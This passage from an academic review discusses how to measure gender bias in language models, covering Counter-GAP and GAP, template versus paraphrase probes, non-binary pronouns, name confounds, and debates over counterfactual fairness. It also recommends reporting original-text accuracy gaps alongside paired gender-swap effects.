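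Taken literally, the definition of a gender-neutral model that Xie and colleagues use would forbid a model from using "she" to rule out the men in a passage, even though doing so is part of understanding English. Their scoring avoids this problem because it compares right and wrong answers, and the right name changes with the pronoun, so a model that uses "she" correctly can be right on both versions.

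The bias score alone still wouldn't reveal a loss of factual gender. Counter-GAP's passages each name two men and two women, so a model that could no longer match "she" to women's names would have four candidates instead of two. It might make as many extra mistakes with "he" as with "she", and the difference in accuracy between the two pronouns could even shrink. Reports of successful debiasing methods should therefore include accuracy as well as the change in bias.

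### Grammatical gender, non-binary people and names

GAP classifies a passage by the gender of its pronoun, which in English nearly always matches the gender of the person. Kocijan and colleagues point out that researchers would have to distinguish a word's grammatical gender from the person's gender before applying GAP's method to languages such as German or Russian. In German, for example, "die Person" is grammatically feminine even when the person is a man.

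A swap can also change which words a pronoun could refer to. In the German sentence "Der Arzt stellte die Lampe auf den Tisch, weil er..." ("The doctor put the lamp on the table because he..."), "er" could refer to the doctor or the table, since both nouns are masculine. If the doctor is a woman, the pronoun becomes "sie", which could refer to the doctor or the lamp. The two versions might differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to bias. A German benchmark could avoid this by using only neuter objects, such as "das Buch" (the book), which neither pronoun can refer to. French has no neuter nouns, so a French benchmark would need another solution, such as balancing masculine and feminine objects.

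Counter-GAP and GKnow both treat gender as binary, and Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that this contributes to the erasure of non-binary people. Adding a third version of each text is difficult because "they" can also be plural. In "The cashier told the customer that their card was declined", the card might belong to both people. If a model does worse with "their" than with "her", the cause could be the person's gender or the extra ambiguity. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are clearly singular, but they are rare in training text. Benchmarks should still include these versions, because non-binary people get worse results when a model mishandles their pronouns, whatever the cause, and should report each comparison separately.

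Names raise a similar problem because they signal more than gender. Changing Mildred to Kevin also takes decades off the person's likely age. Researchers who use names to study racial discrimination must likewise assume that people respond to the race a name suggests and not to something else about it. Butler and Homola call this assumption excludability in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, and they tested it with an experiment that used many names and detailed public records.

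Young and Matthews drew each replacement name from a pool for the patient's race, so that the swap would change gender but not race. In Counter-GAP, all four names come from the same passage of a novel and so usually fit the same period, though a lord and a housemaid may still have names that suggest different classes.

Exchanging names of the same gender, as Counter-GAP does, shows how much a model reacts to names in general, but it doesn't reveal systematic differences between the masculine and feminine names. If all the women in a benchmark had old-fashioned names and all the men had modern ones, exchanging two women's names would leave the age difference in place. To prevent such differences, researchers can match the two sets of names on typical birth year, race and class, and use enough names that no single one has much influence.

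### Clean templates and ordinary prose

Templates avoid most false swaps because researchers choose what each sentence is about, but the results may not carry over to ordinary text. Hai and Li (2026) tested this in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* They wrote 340 pairs of template sentences that differed only in a gender marker, such as "man" or "woman", and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the masculine sentences from the feminine ones using only the numbers inside language models.

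They measured the separation s, which is the distance between the average masculine and feminine states divided by the spread within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the best possible probe ranks a random pair of sentences correctly with probability

AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At s = 4 the AUC is already 0.998, so a nearly perfect probe says little about how large the separation is.

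Hai and Li then had another language model paraphrase the templates and kept only pairs in which both paraphrases preserved the marker. The table shows the resulting separation for gender.

| Model | Templates | Paraphrases | Probe's AUC on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4 | 5.3 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 9.3 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.984 |

The separation fell by roughly half in the two GPT-2 models and by two thirds in Qwen, the most recent of the three. Results for race, religion and age were similar. Hai and Li conclude that the regularity of templates inflates measured separations, and that researchers should expect about half as much in more natural text.

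The drop may also reflect a wider spread within each group, since paraphrases vary more in wording than templates do. The separation would then fall even if the distance between the masculine and feminine averages stayed the same. The experiment measures a model's representations rather than its behavior, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing would halve a gap in accuracy. Like the WinoBias results, though, it suggests caution about the size of effects measured on templates. Templates work well for detecting whether a model responds to gender at all, while natural pairs give a better idea of how much that response matters in practice.

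### The harm that pairs leave out

Even a perfect set of pairs measures only the effect of gender when the content is held fixed. Someone who uses a model on real texts may care more about whether it works as well on the texts people write about women as on those they write about men.

Unfamiliar words, whose effect Kocijan and colleagues wanted to leave in GAP's score, are an example of a content difference that matters. If a model's developers built its vocabulary mostly from text about men, passages about women would contain more words missing from that vocabulary. The resulting errors would come from the developers' choice and would affect women more.

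Suppose that a model gets 90% of passages right when every word is in its vocabulary and 60% when one isn't. If 10% of the passages about men and 20% of the passages about women contain a word outside its vocabulary, its accuracy is 87% on men and 84% on women. A gender swap leaves that word in both versions, so every pair shows a gender effect of zero. The 3-point gap is entirely a content effect, but it still puts women at a disadvantage, which the developers could fix with a better vocabulary.

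Some content effects can reflect ordinary difficulty rather than bias. If passages about women name more people, for example, even a careful, unbiased human reader might make more mistakes on them. Kocijan and colleagues had to decide which properties count as ordinary difficulty and which might be signs of bias. Pairs avoid that decision by removing the effects of all these properties. This helps a developer who wants to know whether the pronoun causes errors, but it is a disadvantage for a customer deciding whether to use the model.

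The boundary is also unclear because a model can associate content with a gender even when it contains no gendered words. Hai and Li trained probes on explicit markers such as "man" and "woman", then applied them to 160 sentences about professions that mentioned no gender. The probes distinguished jobs held mostly by men from jobs held mostly by women with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The sentences cover only 16 professions, so this is weaker evidence than 160 independent examples would be. But if a model treats nursing as feminine and therefore handles texts about nurses less well, changing a nurse from a woman to a man may not remove the disadvantage, because both texts would still be about a nurse.

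### Whether gender can change while everything else stays fixed

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise the more basic objection that we cannot vary sex separately from its social meaning.

They mainly criticize the kind of causal graph that researchers use to separate direct from indirect effects of sex in the Berkeley admissions case. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex. This assumes modularity: each arrow represents a separate mechanism that we can change without affecting the others.

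Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the problem with an analogy to religion. A cause and its effect exist separately, like a thrown rock and a broken window. Sunday Mass and the Pope's infallibility are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so they are not its effects. One person can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic. But if all Catholics attended a Saturday service at a temple instead, being Catholic would mean something different, and it might affect people's lives differently.

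They argue that the same is true of sex. The expectation that men are suited to mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man. If we hold all such associations fixed, there is no "sex on its own" left whose effect we could measure. They extend this criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. Kohler-Hausmann's earlier paper, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), called the counterfactual model of racial discrimination wrong.

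Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audit studies change a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, rather than race itself. Weinberger discusses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Giving a commoner a cape and a stick is a good way to test whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently, even though a cape doesn't make someone a Royal and studying capes won't explain the hierarchy.

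In Weinberger's terms, researchers test how a category C affects an outcome Y by setting a signal S of that category to the value it would have if C were different, then observing Y. The test works only if S reliably tracks C and carries no other relevant information. In the best-known audit study of this kind, the researchers dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome because survey respondents didn't perceive them as Black, although birth records showed that these names were disproportionately given to African-American children.

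This reply suits language benchmarks even better than hiring experiments, because a benchmark edits only text. The customer in "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined" has no childhood or career that would have been different for a man. The model receives only words, so a researcher can change "her" to "his" and leave the rest alone.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that experiments like this are possible. They say it is easy to tell a decision-maker that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the decision, but they object to treating the result as the effect of Catholicism by itself. By the same argument, a benchmark pair shows how a model responds to "she" instead of "he" in a particular text, not the effect of being a woman. This narrower result is enough to show that a model's accuracy depends on gendered words when it shouldn't. Islam (2026),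 in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, is similarly cautious about 660 pairs of climate messages that language models wrote for male and female audiences, calling the comparison diagnostic instead of a test of causal counterfactual fairness.

The objection is stronger about what the narrower result leaves out. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, which researchers commonly equate with discriminatory treatment. Weinberger thinks that employers do respond to perceived race, but that it is too narrow to replace race in a causal model. A candidate may have fewer qualifications because of earlier discrimination, and the current employer's perception can't explain that. Similarly, a model's response to a pronoun can't explain why texts about women differ from texts about men.

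Researchers also have to choose what to hold fixed. Weinberger discusses a legal dispute over a man fired for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests sex discrimination, but a woman married to a woman would also have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Someone swapping gender in a text about a man and his husband must likewise choose whether to change one person or both. The text doesn't determine which comparison is right, so it is safest to run both and report them separately.

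*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes backtracking counterfactuals as a way to avoid the disputed assumption. Researchers use them to ask what else would have been different if the person's gender had been different, rather than changing only gender. For a woman's biography, this would mean asking what people would have written about a comparable man, including their choice of topics and words. Swapping pronouns can't produce that text, and different researchers would probably imagine different versions of it. But the question is closer to the concern about unequal service than a gender swap is.

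### What reporting both measures would show

A paired benchmark built from real texts already contains the data for both measures. The gap on the original texts shows whether the model works equally well on what people wrote about men and women, and the average difference within pairs shows the effect of gender.

For SpanBERT-large on Counter-GAP, the two figures were −3.19 and +1.85 points. Someone using the system to index these novels would get slightly better results on the passages about women, but its developer would learn that it does slightly worse on a passage about women than on the same passage about men.

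If a model made many more mistakes on the original passages about women than on those about men, but swapping the genders had no effect, training it on gender-swapped copies would probably do little to close the gap. The developer would need to look at the content instead. Testing people on the original passages would help. If they also made more mistakes on the passages about women, those passages might just be more ambiguous. If only the model did worse, its vocabulary or training data would be a more likely cause.

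The gap on the original texts is useful only if those texts resemble what people will give the model. Young and Matthews sampled their patient records to cover all levels of urgency, so 16.8% of the patients in their sample were in the most urgent category, compared with 5.9% at the hospital. They note that to predict the effect in a real emergency department, the results would have to be weighted to match its patients. The average over pairs would need the same weighting, because the gender effect varies with the complaint. Chest pain, where DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings were most lopsided, makes up about an eighth of the sample but 8% of the hospital's visits.

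Researchers should also recheck both measures after any attempt to reduce bias, since improving one measure can worsen another. Islam tried to make climate messages for different audiences more alike, using a persuasive-language score that counts words expressing agency, certainty and commands. Narrowing the gap in this score widened the average gap in language-model judges' ratings of assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth.
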